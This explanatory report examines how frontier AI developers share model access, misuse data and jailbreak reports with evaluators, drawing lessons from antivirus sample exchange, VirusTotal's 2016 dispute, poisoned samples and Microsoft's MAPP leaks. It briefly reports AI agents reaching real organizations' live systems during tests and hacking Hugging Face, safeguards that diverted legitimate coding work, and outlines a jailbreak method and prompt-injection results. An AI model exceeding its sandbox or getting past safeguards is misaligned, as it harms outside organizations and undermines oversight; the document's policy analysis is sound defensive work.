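# Information sharing between frontier AI developers and outside safety vendors

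## Who shares what with whom, and why it is difficult

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They and safety vendors exchange model access, misuse data and reports of flaws. A safety vendor is any outside organization, paid or unpaid, that tests models, builds safeguards or tracks misuse. A vendor whose job is testing is usually called an evaluator.

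Developers and outside safety vendors need each other. Before release, only the developer has the model. After release, the developer usually runs it too, and can see who tries to abuse it. Outsiders have no product to defend and may have expertise the developer lacks, and they keep finding ways around safeguards that the developer's own staff missed. Most of the exchange is voluntary, so it depends heavily on what each side fears from sharing.

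### The parties

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes three jobs that outsiders do for developers. They check whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions, examine the same safety claims with their own methods, and supply knowledge the developer lacks in house, such as biosecurity expertise.

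Commercial testing firms do some of this work. Irregular is Anthropic's partner for cybersecurity evaluations, and their partnership has shown that even a small gap in shared information can do damage. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the live systems of real organizations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test systems connected to the internet.

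Non-profit evaluators work on different terms. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models can act on their own, then sent two staff members to OpenAI, along with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit. The three took no payment, spent six days on the premises, and looked mostly at one week of model behavior. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope.

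Safeguard builders make tools that developers use to attack and harden their defenses. Gray Swan, for example, develops tools for automated red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks that hid instructions in material a model reads while it works. Given 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor.

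Governments also have testers. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023; its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but note that it has no legal power to compel access and depends on developers' goodwill. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026. The Straits Times, in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), reports that a month later the Trump administration dropped a request that American developers withhold unreleased models from the institute. Requests like this may limit what even a willing developer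 can share.

Independent researchers have the least standing. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training program MATS, emailed the developer xAI about a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works across many harmful requests. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

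### What moves between them

The developer decides how much access to a model evaluators get, from seeing only its outputs to full control of its internals. Before release, only the developer can act on what evaluators find, so timing matters a great deal. Apollo Research, a non-profit that looks for scheming in models, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

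Outside testers' findings also become outdated when the developer next changes the model or its safeguards. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. OpenAI then said that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI's findings were a few changes out of date, and the public had only OpenAI's word that the launch version blocked those jailbreaks.

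Leaked access would expose the developer's secrets and might do even more harm to everyone else. Charnock and colleagues note that even token probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to possible next words, can reveal its size and architecture. An evaluator who can inspect safety classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen inputs and outputs, learns how to get past them. Developers also sometimes give testers a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, and a malicious tester could use it for a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that developers can manage the risk with temporary accounts, audit logs and access through a controlled interface.

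A 2026 case should temper that confidence a little. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorized group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from general release. The group got in partly because one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic, and it had not used the model for cyberattacks. A contractor is not an evaluator, but both are outsiders with some legitimate standing, and wider access increases the number of such people.

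Misuse data are records of people trying to use a model for harm: their prompts, the model's outputs, signals from their accounts and descriptions of who they are. The developer holds these records because it runs the service. It can ban the account, but a rival developer could also look for the same person among its own users, a safeguard builder could train a classifier on the prompts, and a government could pursue the actor. The information each of them needs goes out of date at a different rate. An account name is useless once its owner has opened another, perhaps the same day, but a description of the method may stay useful for months.

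Published reports are useful for learning about tactics but far too slow for catching anyone. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists eight OpenAI publications on malicious use between February 2024 and October 2025, or roughly one every three months. Sharing the raw records would be faster but would carry other risks. A leak would expose private conversations, including some from people the developer had wrongly suspected, and would show actual offenders what had given them away. The model outputs in those records might also contain the instructions that safeguards are meant to withhold.

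Reports of flaws mostly go in the opposite direction, from outsiders to developers. Whoever finds a jailbreak has the information, and there may be many jailbreaks to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. The affected model's developer can act on a report, and so can other developers, because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models.

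Speed matters because the next person to find a flaw may be less scrupulous than the first. A leak does much more harm before the fix, when attackers can still use the flaw. Coordinated disclosure has therefore long been the norm in software security. The finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, and anyone else who learns of the flaw in the meantime keeps it secret under an embargo.

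### Why information is awkward to trade

Information can be copied at almost no cost, and many recipients can use it at once. Unlike a microscope that a laboratory lends out, it cannot be taken back once shared.

Information is easy to copy and doesn't wear out, which favors sharing it. Once a red team has spent weeks finding a jailbreak, it can send it to five more developers with little extra effort and without making its own model less safe. But shared information can't be recalled, which favors caution, because every extra recipient is one more place from which it can leak. In the Mythos Preview case, according to Fortune, the group guessed where the model was located from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. A company can't take back that kind of knowledge the way it can change a leaked password.

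A developer can switch off an evaluator's access to a model, but the evaluator keeps what it learned. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

Shared information can't be taken back, so companies usually rely on contracts to limit how recipients use it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have shared information with one another under a 2025 agreement that limits recipients to nine listed uses, all related to safety and security. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a recipient has kept to such a list, because an engineer could read about a rival's weakness and design the next model a little differently without leaving any record.

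Jailbreaks are also hard to price, because nobody can judge what one is worth without seeing it, and a developer that has seen it no longer needs to buy it. In practice, researchers hand over the finding with no assurance of payment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers then grade the submission themselves, often against criteria that the researcher cannot see.

### Free-riding, liability and distrust

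Free-riding is using what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. Suppose two developers agree to swap jailbreaks. One keeps a large red team and shares everything it finds, while the other lets its red team go and relies on what it receives. Both models are safer for a while, but only one company is paying for the work. When that company notices, it has reason to cut its red team too, and the sharing stops. Antivirus firms had a dispute of this kind over VirusTotal, a shared service for scanning suspicious files.

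Legal liability gives developers a reason not to answer reports of dangerous flaws. Acknowledging a report creates a record that victims' lawyers could seek if the flaw later contributes to a disaster. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect, but cannot show, that this explains some of the unanswered emails. Researchers also face legal risk, because probing for harmful outputs usually violates the developer's terms of use, and the safe harbors that protect good-faith security research from legal action often exclude jailbreaks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, identifies antitrust concerns and contractual limits as further legal obstacles.

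Distrust is the most general of the three problems, and the Claude Fable 5 case is the clearest example. Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic described a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had seen only verbal evidence, while the administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner". There was no neutral body that both sides would believe. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic cut off public access altogether. The model came back online after two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

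### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing" loosely for anything a company tells anyone about a safety problem. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When | Continuously, before anything has gone wrong | After an event that meets set criteria, within a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
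| Direction | Among all participants | From the company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
| Basis | Usually voluntary, and dependent on trust | Usually a legal duty | The developer's own plans and staff |

Anthropic's July incidents illustrate the difference between incident response, incident reporting and information sharing. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, which is incident response. A formal notice to a government body would be incident reporting. Telling other developers and testers how a sandbox came to have a live internet connection, so that they can check their own, is information sharing, which the following sections cover.

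The line matters in practice. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will say less in a sharing group if taking part can trigger a duty to report. It also wants near-misses and early warnings to go through voluntary channels, because a broad reporting duty would make serious cases harder to spot. Its members have an obvious interest in light reporting duties, but its point about incentives still holds.

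### Why antivirus companies and sector centers are useful comparisons

Companies in other industries have faced similar problems. Antivirus companies exchange copies of suspicious files, called samples, with their competitors. Like a jailbreak, a sample is easy to copy, useful to every defender, and dangerous in the wrong hands. In sectors such as banking, companies share security warnings through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), so each member learns of attacks it has not yet suffered. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends an ISAC for frontier developers for this reason. It notes that the one proposed in the US government's AI Action Plan would serve critical infrastructure sectors that use AI but not the companies that build it.

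A software patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, but most frontier models run on their developer's servers, so one change reaches every user at once, as the overnight disappearance of Fable 5 showed. Outside defenders therefore have less to do once the developer knows of a flaw, and it matters more that the developer hears of it and acts. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download and run them. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that developers have very little control over how people use these models.

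Jailbreaks also differ from software flaws in that they often have no clean patch. A software flaw is usually a mistake in specific lines of code, whereas a model's refusals depend on a boundary learned from examples. CNAS explains that such a boundary is always approximate and so always exploitable somewhere.

AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, from February 2026, exploits the boundary between prompts a model refuses and prompts that get through. The attacker takes harmful prompts that the model refuses and scrambles their text until some get through. The attacker then adds a piece of text and adjusts it to keep the share that gets through high while removing the scrambling step by step, until the prompts read normally and still work. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported no universal jailbreaks in 1,700 hours of red-teaming, yet AISI broke Fable 5 in single-turn conversations within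 hours.

Developers can make their safeguards catch more risky requests, but the safeguards then catch more harmless ones as well. Fable 5 launched with safeguards that sent risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quoted an Anthropic manager who expected some legitimate scientific and security work to be redirected too. When Fable 5 returned, some routine coding and debugging also went to the weaker model, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

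There is disagreement about how bad this trade-off must be. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure program for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. If Google is right, an embargo that lasts "until the fix" has no clear end date. Even if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, a fix may have drawbacks for ordinary users, which gives a developer a reason to argue that the flaw was never serious.

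## How antivirus companies exchanged malware samples

Antivirus companies have traded malware samples with their competitors for more than thirty years. A few dozen researchers who knew each other personally began the practice, and it grew into an automated service that handles more than a million files a day. Some companies took far more from that service than they gave. Unknown people also submitted doctored files to it, and antivirus products then quarantined harmless software on customers' computers.

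### Swaps among acquaintances

The Computer Antivirus Research Organization (CARO) formed on December 10, 1990, when there were about 150 computer viruses, according to *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*. It began with fewer than ten members, who joined as individuals. Some worked for antivirus companies and some for universities. A member who changed jobs kept his place, and his old company could not send a replacement. Skulason (1994), one of the founders, described the group in *CARO* as something like a drinking club, with no fees or formal charter.

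One CARO member would bring a portable server to a meeting, and the others would bring laptops and cables. Each member uploaded the viruses they had recently received and downloaded everyone else's. CARO kept no central collection, so a thief would have had to steal samples from a member.

CARO's members were strict about who could join, because a live virus could do damage outside the group. They voted on each candidate, and any member could veto. A candidate also needed enough yes votes, and strangers usually failed because too many members abstained. By August 1994 the group still had only about 30 members.

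CARO also had the WildList, a record of the viruses infecting people's machines, which Joe Wells of Symantec compiled from reports around the world. Vendors could use it to decide which viruses to deal with first. Detecting viruses "in the wild" also became commercially important. According to CRN's *Early Days On The Antivirus Front*, earning the VB 100 award for it virtually guaranteed a product's success.

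This caution disadvantaged outsiders. Harley, Myers and Willems (2010) noted that newcomers who wanted to test antivirus products had always found it difficult to get samples. Skulason acknowledged that there might be "a grain of truth" in the charge of elitism. But the industry continued to rely on personal trust. In *It really comes down to beer*, Eckelberry (2016) recalled urging the new manager of his antivirus lab to spend as much time as possible drinking with other experts at conferences.

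### From swaps to a daily feed

Personal swaps could not keep up with the number of files. VirusTotal, which replaced much of this trade, began as an internal tool at Hispasec Sistemas, a Spanish security company that wanted to compare how antivirus products handled the same threat. Hispasec opened it to the public in June 2004. *Large scale malware collection*, by Canto, Dacier and colleagues, reported that VirusTotal received 8,400 files in its first month and almost a million a month by 2008. In June 2008, it received 493,776 distinct files that at least one antivirus engine flagged, or about one every five seconds. Canto and colleagues suspected that malware writers, who by then wanted money more than fame, were automatically repackaging the same programs in many disguises.

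Google bought VirusTotal in 2012. Reuters put its 2016 volume at about 400,000 suspicious files a day, while Silicon UK's *VirusTotal Policy Change Sparks Battle Between Security’s ‘Old Guard’ And New Generation* put it at more than a million submissions. Even the lower figure was too many files for any company to examine by hand.

Anyone could upload a suspicious file to VirusTotal and get back results from many antivirus engines, the programs that detect malicious files. In return for supplying the engines, companies received new samples without needing a personal contact at a rival firm or anyone's vote.

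Open pools have also appeared since then. One of them, MalwareBazaar, received 635,000 unique samples from the security community between September 2020 and November 2023, according to *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024). That is far fewer than VirusTotal receives, but such a pool would have helped anyone shut out of the earlier exchanges.

### What happens to one file

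Suppose an accountant receives an invoice as an email attachment. Her antivirus product doesn't flag it, but she is suspicious and uploads it to VirusTotal.

VirusTotal first computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. If someone has already uploaded the same file, VirusTotal has a stored report. If not, it passes the file to the engines of 71 outside vendors, according to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025). Each engine returns a verdict, and the accountant gets a report that lists them all. If 12 of the 71 flag the file, she has to decide for herself whether that is enough to call it malicious. Researchers have to make the same decision. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal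 and found that 50 treated a single flag as enough.

According to Canto and colleagues, in 2008 VirusTotal usually sent an antivirus vendor any file that the vendor's own engine missed but at least one other engine flagged. It also sent files that the vendor's engine caught only through a generic pattern or a rule of thumb, perhaps because the vendor might want to write a more exact detection. Vendors could ask for fewer files, and some wanted only those flagged by a minimum number of engines or by every engine on a chosen list. Even so, some received as many as 10,000 samples a day.

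The vendor then works out what the file does, writes a detection for it and sends the update to its customers. The next accountant who receives the same invoice is protected, even though the vendor did not get the file from its own customers.

Vendors often skip part of the analysis. Eckelberry, who had run an antivirus lab, explained that if two high-quality engines flagged a file, a researcher could be confident it was malicious and add a detection without much further thought. This saved an enormous amount of time, and he saw nothing wrong with it. But it meant that VirusTotal was passing on both samples, which a vendor still has to analyze, and verdicts from other vendors' engines, which caused most of the later trouble.

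### The dispute of May 2016

VirusTotal sold access to verdicts through an API, an interface that lets one company's software query another's automatically. A security company could look up an unknown file from a customer's computer and block it if enough engines had flagged it. Eckelberry pointed out that this amounted to building an antivirus product out of other companies' work. He had a stake in this because he sat on the board of Malwarebytes, which contributed an engine.

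The companies he had in mind called themselves "next-generation" and sold machine learning as the successor to antivirus signatures. Several subscribed to VirusTotal but supplied no engine. The older vendors thought it was worse that some also used VirusTotal's public results in their marketing to show how much malware the older products missed. According to SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars*, VirusTotal became worried that the older vendors would leave and withdraw their engines.

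VirusTotal changed its rules on May 4, 2016, announcing in *Maintaining a healthy community* that any scanning company that wanted to receive antivirus results through the API would have to add its own detector to the public interface. New scanners would also have to show a certification or independent reviews from testers who followed the best practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Antivirus companies, researchers and testers had founded AMTSO around 2008 to improve antivirus testing.

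SecurityWeek reported that vendors would need certification from AMTSO itself, but the rule's text was less strict. AMTSO's general manager, Dennis Batchelder, said the announcement took the organization by surprise. AMTSO later wrote recommendations that included balanced two-way sharing of samples and equal treatment of old and new vendors.

VirusTotal did not name the companies that would lose access. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the change would affect Cylance, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, along with some smaller firms, according to Firstpost's *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016). The companies gave very different accounts:

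- Cylance said it had given up the verdicts two weeks earlier, after deciding not to share its technology. Its research chief said that Cylance had not suffered but that many rival products were "simply not functioning right now". He would not name them.
- Palo Alto Networks (2016) said there was no impact on its customers, because its own analysis service, WildFire, judged files and it did not rely on outside verdicts. It also said that it would still receive all of VirusTotal's file samples. It did not say whether it had lost the verdicts.
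- CrowdStrike said it was negotiating and that VirusTotal had not cut it off by the Saturday after the announcement.
- SentinelOne acknowledged that VirusTotal had cut it off against its will. SentinelOne argued that its product watched programs as they ran, so it needed a live computer, and VirusTotal could only run scanners on files. It had already replaced VirusTotal, one of seven outside sources it used, with another provider.

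Raimund Genes, chief technology officer of Trend Micro, an older vendor, had pushed for the change. He complained that the newcomers were taking from VirusTotal "without giving back", according to The Register's *Infosec freeloaders not welcome as malware silo VirusTotal gets tough*. Andreas Marx, who ran the testing firm AV-TEST, expected detection scores to drop for companies without access. If he was right, the rule also left those companies' customers less protected, at least for a time.

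CrowdStrike was the first to come in. CrowdStrike (2016) said it had worked with VirusTotal for three months on the integration, and VirusTotal (2016) announced its scanner in August, with Invincea's a day later. The others took longer, as VirusTotal (2017) and its later announcements show:

| Company | Position in May 2016 | Scanner joined VirusTotal | Time after the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
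| CrowdStrike | Negotiating | August 25, 2016 | 16 weeks |
| Invincea | Not among those named to Reuters | August 26, 2016 | 16 weeks |
| Palo Alto Networks | "No impact" | March 7, 2017 | 10 months |
| SentinelOne | Cut off | March 15, 2017 | 10 months |
| Cylance | Had already withdrawn | July 6, 2017 | 14 months |

### What the rule fixed and what it left alone

The rule worked by the measure VirusTotal had chosen. Within 14 months, every company that Reuters had named was contributing a scanner, including Cylance, which had said it would not share its technology. The threat was credible because VirusTotal could withhold new verdicts from any company that stopped contributing, and old verdicts quickly become less useful when new malware arrives every few seconds.

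SentinelOne's objection was less fundamental than it sounded. In May 2016 the company insisted that it would never be a "scan engine", but ten months later it contributed an engine called Static ML, which examined files without running them.

The rule did less to ensure the quality of what vendors contributed. Palo Alto Networks built its scanner specially for VirusTotal and did not sell it. The scanner compared Windows files with the company's signatures for known malware. This let other vendors see what Palo Alto had identified, but the scanner did not include WildFire, the company's system for the harder task of judging unfamiliar files.

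Eckelberry had hoped that buyers would see how good the newer products were, but this was unlikely because VirusTotal's terms forbid using its results to compare products. Such comparisons can mislead. Zhu and colleagues installed the desktop versions of 36 products and compared them with the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal. For every product, the two versions disagreed on some files, and 25 products caught more malware on VirusTotal than on the desktop. The older vendors' engines on VirusTotal were incomplete as well. SecurityWeek's *Machine Learning CrowdStrike Joins VirusTotal* quotes an F-Secure adviser as saying that much of his company's detection depended on regular updates that would be extremely hard to reproduce for 50 vendors at once.

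A bigger gap was that the rule did not address copying by companies that contributed. A company could satisfy it with an engine that simply repeated its rivals' verdicts a few days late. VirusTotal reminded its users that vendors should not copy signatures without their own scrutiny, and it set up an email address for reports of abuse, but outsiders would have struggled to prove it. The rule also set no quota for contributions, whereas the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, sets one for its members.

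### Copied verdicts

The industry already knew that antivirus companies copied one another's detections. In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

Kaspersky repeated the test on a larger scale and showed the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files with fake detections, according to Kaspersky's own account, Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. Reuters later described the test as involving ten files, omitting the ten without fake detections. Kaspersky's account gives no results for those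 ten, which would be the natural comparison. Kaspersky acknowledges that aggressive rules of thumb probably explain some of the flags.

Kaspersky blamed the copying on the magazines that commissioned product tests. Testers used hundreds of thousands of samples and could check only some by hand, so for the rest they relied partly on whether most scanners flagged a file. A vendor that correctly passed a harmless file would lose points if its rivals had flagged it, so copying their detections was a way to protect its score.

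ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) criticized Kaspersky's test. Several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and one had called them "suspicious" instead of malicious, and only in its online scanner. ESET, itself an antivirus company, thought that a vendor might reasonably flag a file for a short time because a respected rival had done so, then withdraw the flag after analysis. It also reported that at least two products had started to flag another harmless program made with the same software tools, so Kaspersky's test may have caused new errors. ESET thought the real fault was that people did not check samples. The two companies soon agreed on the main points in a joint post, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*.

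Dr.Web, another Russian vendor, ran a similar test. It sent testing laboratories slightly modified clean files, which it had never flagged as malicious itself, and told them the files were clean. Its chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that seven products flagged the files at once and half of all the products did a week later.

Both vendors had a commercial interest in showing that rivals copied them. Academic measurements are more neutral and cover far more files. Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 files first submitted to VirusTotal on August 31, 2018, and had 65 engines rescan them daily for more than a year. Some groups of engines gave nearly the same sequence of verdicts, and some engines tended to change their verdicts after particular other engines did. An earlier study of 734,000 programs, summarized in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus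 Consensus Through Time* (2022), likewise found strongly correlated groups but no consensus across all engines.

Copying doesn't explain all of this. Vendors license their engines to each other, and some companies own several products. *MalDICT* (2023) identified 11 products that used the BitDefender engine to some degree. Zhu and colleagues add that two engines may both be reacting to the same outside blacklist, one more slowly than the other. The pattern also varied by file type. F-Secure's engine tended to follow others on Windows files but led them on Android apps.

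The cause makes little difference to someone reading a VirusTotal report, though. If 11 engines flag a file and all of them run on BitDefender's technology, the reader may have only one opinion. This also weakens the shortcut Eckelberry described, because two good engines that agree may not have reached their verdicts independently. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines engines' verdicts, counts matching answers from related products as a single vote.

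### Poisoned samples

If vendors trust each other's verdicts, someone who causes one vendor to reach a wrong verdict may cause others to reach it too. In August 2015 Reuters, citing two former employees who asked to remain anonymous, reported that Kaspersky had deliberately caused such errors for more than ten years. The former employees said Kaspersky had targeted Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others, partly because its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, felt that smaller rivals were stealing his work.

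The method they described differed from the 2010 test. Engineers would take a legitimate file found on many PCs, insert bad code so that it looked infected, and send the doctored copy anonymously to VirusTotal. Rival vendors would correctly flag it. But if the copy was similar enough to the original, their products would then flag the original too, and might disable it on their customers' machines.

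Kaspersky (2015) called the allegations false and blamed disgruntled former employees. It said the 2010 test was a one-time experiment with harmless files, which it had made public, and that it had been a victim of doctored files in 2012. When Reuters asked two weeks later about emails it had obtained, Kaspersky said they might not be genuine and again denied the campaign.

Someone was certainly poisoning the shared samples. In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined a piece of printer code. Batchelder, who then ran Microsoft's antimalware research and later moved to AMTSO, found after about six hours that someone had inserted bad code into a copy of the legitimate file. His team eventually found thousands of such files. AVG's former technology chief described about four waves of bad samples a year for four years, and Avast found many doctored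 network drivers.

The case against Kaspersky in particular is much weaker. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. A manager at Symantec, a Kaspersky competitor, said Symantec had investigated the attacks and had some suspects, but Kaspersky was not one of them (The Register, 2015). Nobody has publicly established who carried out the attacks, though Avast's operations chief suspected malware writers who "wanted to have some fun".

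Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit. He said the industry's systems depended on trust, and he wanted to fix that weakness regardless of who had exploited it. Leading vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare experiences and agree on a plan. AVG built filters to screen out the bad samples, and Kaspersky said it had improved its algorithms. In 2015, security executives told Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted a competitor's verdict without question.

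This extra checking takes work. Kurt Wismer, a reader commenting on KrebsOnSecurity's story, argued that rival vendors were the least likely of all sources to send bad information, and that if every company re-examined every file, they would duplicate each other's work instead of dividing it. Another reader replied that customers were paying for an independent check. Both had a point, and the choice depends on how much work checking takes. A vendor can often easily test whether a file matches known clean software, which would catch the worst mistakes before they reach customers. Companies that pool jailbreaks would need a similarly easy test, because a safeguard trained on mislabeled prompts would block legitimate users.

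## Early access for vetted defenders: Microsoft's MAPP and Anthropic's Project Glasswing

In an early access program, a company gives chosen outsiders the details of a flaw, or a powerful model, before the public gets them, so that defenses are ready first. This carries more risk than the trading of samples among antivirus companies, because a recipient who leaks the material before those defenses are in place gives attackers something new. Most of the traded samples were already infecting someone's computer, so at least one attacker had them before any defender did.

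Microsoft has given vetted defenders early information about software flaws since 2008, through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Anthropic began giving vetted defenders early access to its Claude Mythos models in April 2026, through Project Glasswing.

### Why Microsoft tells outsiders early

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Attackers can compare the patched code with the old code to find the flaw, then use it against customers who have not yet installed the patch. Many customers take days or weeks to install it, often because they test it first. When Microsoft (2008) announced MAPP at the Black Hat security conference, it said that exploit code, which takes advantage of a flaw, sometimes appeared within hours of a patch.

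Security vendors could protect customers in the meantime, but antivirus and intrusion-prevention vendors were racing attackers to reverse-engineer the same patches, Microsoft explained in a blog post quoted in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. MAPP was meant to give the vendors a head start.

Suppose an attacker can take over a server by sending it a malformed request. Microsoft describes the request to a vendor the day before the patch comes out. The vendor writes a rule that blocks such requests and sends it to customers on Tuesday. A hospital that needs two weeks to test the patch has some protection during the testing.

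### Who qualifies and what they receive

A MAPP member must sell security products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Microsoft's current rules, products that only detect attacks do not qualify. Companies that make penetration-testing tools or exploit frameworks cannot join, because those products help people attack systems. Applicants must also tell Microsoft about any duty to report vulnerabilities to a third party, such as a government.

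MAPP's membership terms require vendors to write their own protections and forbid them from relying on another company's signatures. On VirusTotal, by contrast, a vendor could copy its rivals' verdicts and hide it fairly easily.

Microsoft sorts members into four tiers by how early they get the material:

| Tier | Notice before Patch Tuesday | Who it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | 6 hours | Members whose countries require them to disclose vulnerabilities |
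| Entry+ | 24 hours | Members with no such duty |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced members who share threat data and deploy protections well |
| Validate | No published figure | Invited members who test Microsoft's guidance before others use it |

Microsoft describes MAPP's lowest tiers inconsistently. It says in one place that all new partners start in Entry, and in another that new partners without a disclosure duty start in Entry+.

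MAPP used to have three tiers. According to an April 2021 Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, the top tier sometimes learned of vulnerabilities weeks before the public. That tier needs more time because its members check the guidance that everyone else will use, but a leak from it would also give attackers the longest lead.

MAPP members receive technical details of security flaws and sometimes proof-of-concept code, a small program that triggers a flaw. A vendor can run the code against its own product to check that the new protection works. Hackers can adapt the code into an attack, so it is probably the most sensitive thing Microsoft sends.

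In return, members give Microsoft feedback on the material ten days after Patch Tuesday. After 30 days, they list the flaws they built protections for and supply data on how those protections performed. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't meet its requirements. This makes free-riding harder than it was on VirusTotal, since Microsoft can see whether members use what they get. Microsoft also learns which attacks its customers are facing.

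Incident responders who don't qualify for MAPP can join a separate program, MAPP for Responders. They get hashes of Microsoft's own files, which help them avoid flagging legitimate software as malicious, but no early warning about flaws.

### The leak that Microsoft proved

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature that lets people control a computer from elsewhere. Two days later, the company learned of public code that could crash unpatched machines. Wee (2012), then a director at Microsoft, wrote that the code's details appeared to match what Microsoft had sent to MAPP members.

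Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognized his own code in the public version. He had given it to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to software makers. ZDI denied leaking it, which left Microsoft as the likely source. The code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, according to SecurityWeek.

In May 2012, Microsoft announced that it had expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, from MAPP for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. Wee (2012) added in *MAPP Update* that Microsoft had strengthened its controls starting with that month's release. Nobody has publicly explained why DPTech leaked the code.

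The damage was probably modest compared with later cases. The code appeared after the patch, so customers who had installed the patch were safe, and Wee knew of no public code that let attackers run their own programs on a victim's machine. But tracing the code's source depended on luck. If its author had not recognized it, Microsoft might have taken much longer to look at MAPP members.

### Two suspected leaks

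The attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021 were far worse. Microsoft told the top tier of MAPP about a critical vulnerability around February 18, according to TechCentral, and released patches on March 2. In between, hackers launched mass attacks on the servers, mostly over the last weekend in February. They compromised more than 60,000 email systems. Microsoft blamed Hafnium, which it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group.

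Security Affairs' *Is there a link between Microsoft Exchange exploits and PoC code* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that tools in the second wave of attacks, from about February 28, resembled proof-of-concept code that Microsoft had sent to partners on February 23. Attacks had already begun before this wave, so the first hackers may have found the flaw without help from MAPP.

Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese members, according to people familiar with it. The company told reporters that it saw "no indications" of a leak from inside Microsoft and that a guilty partner would face consequences, Gizmodo reported. Microsoft has not publicly identified a culprit, so the leak remains a suspicion.

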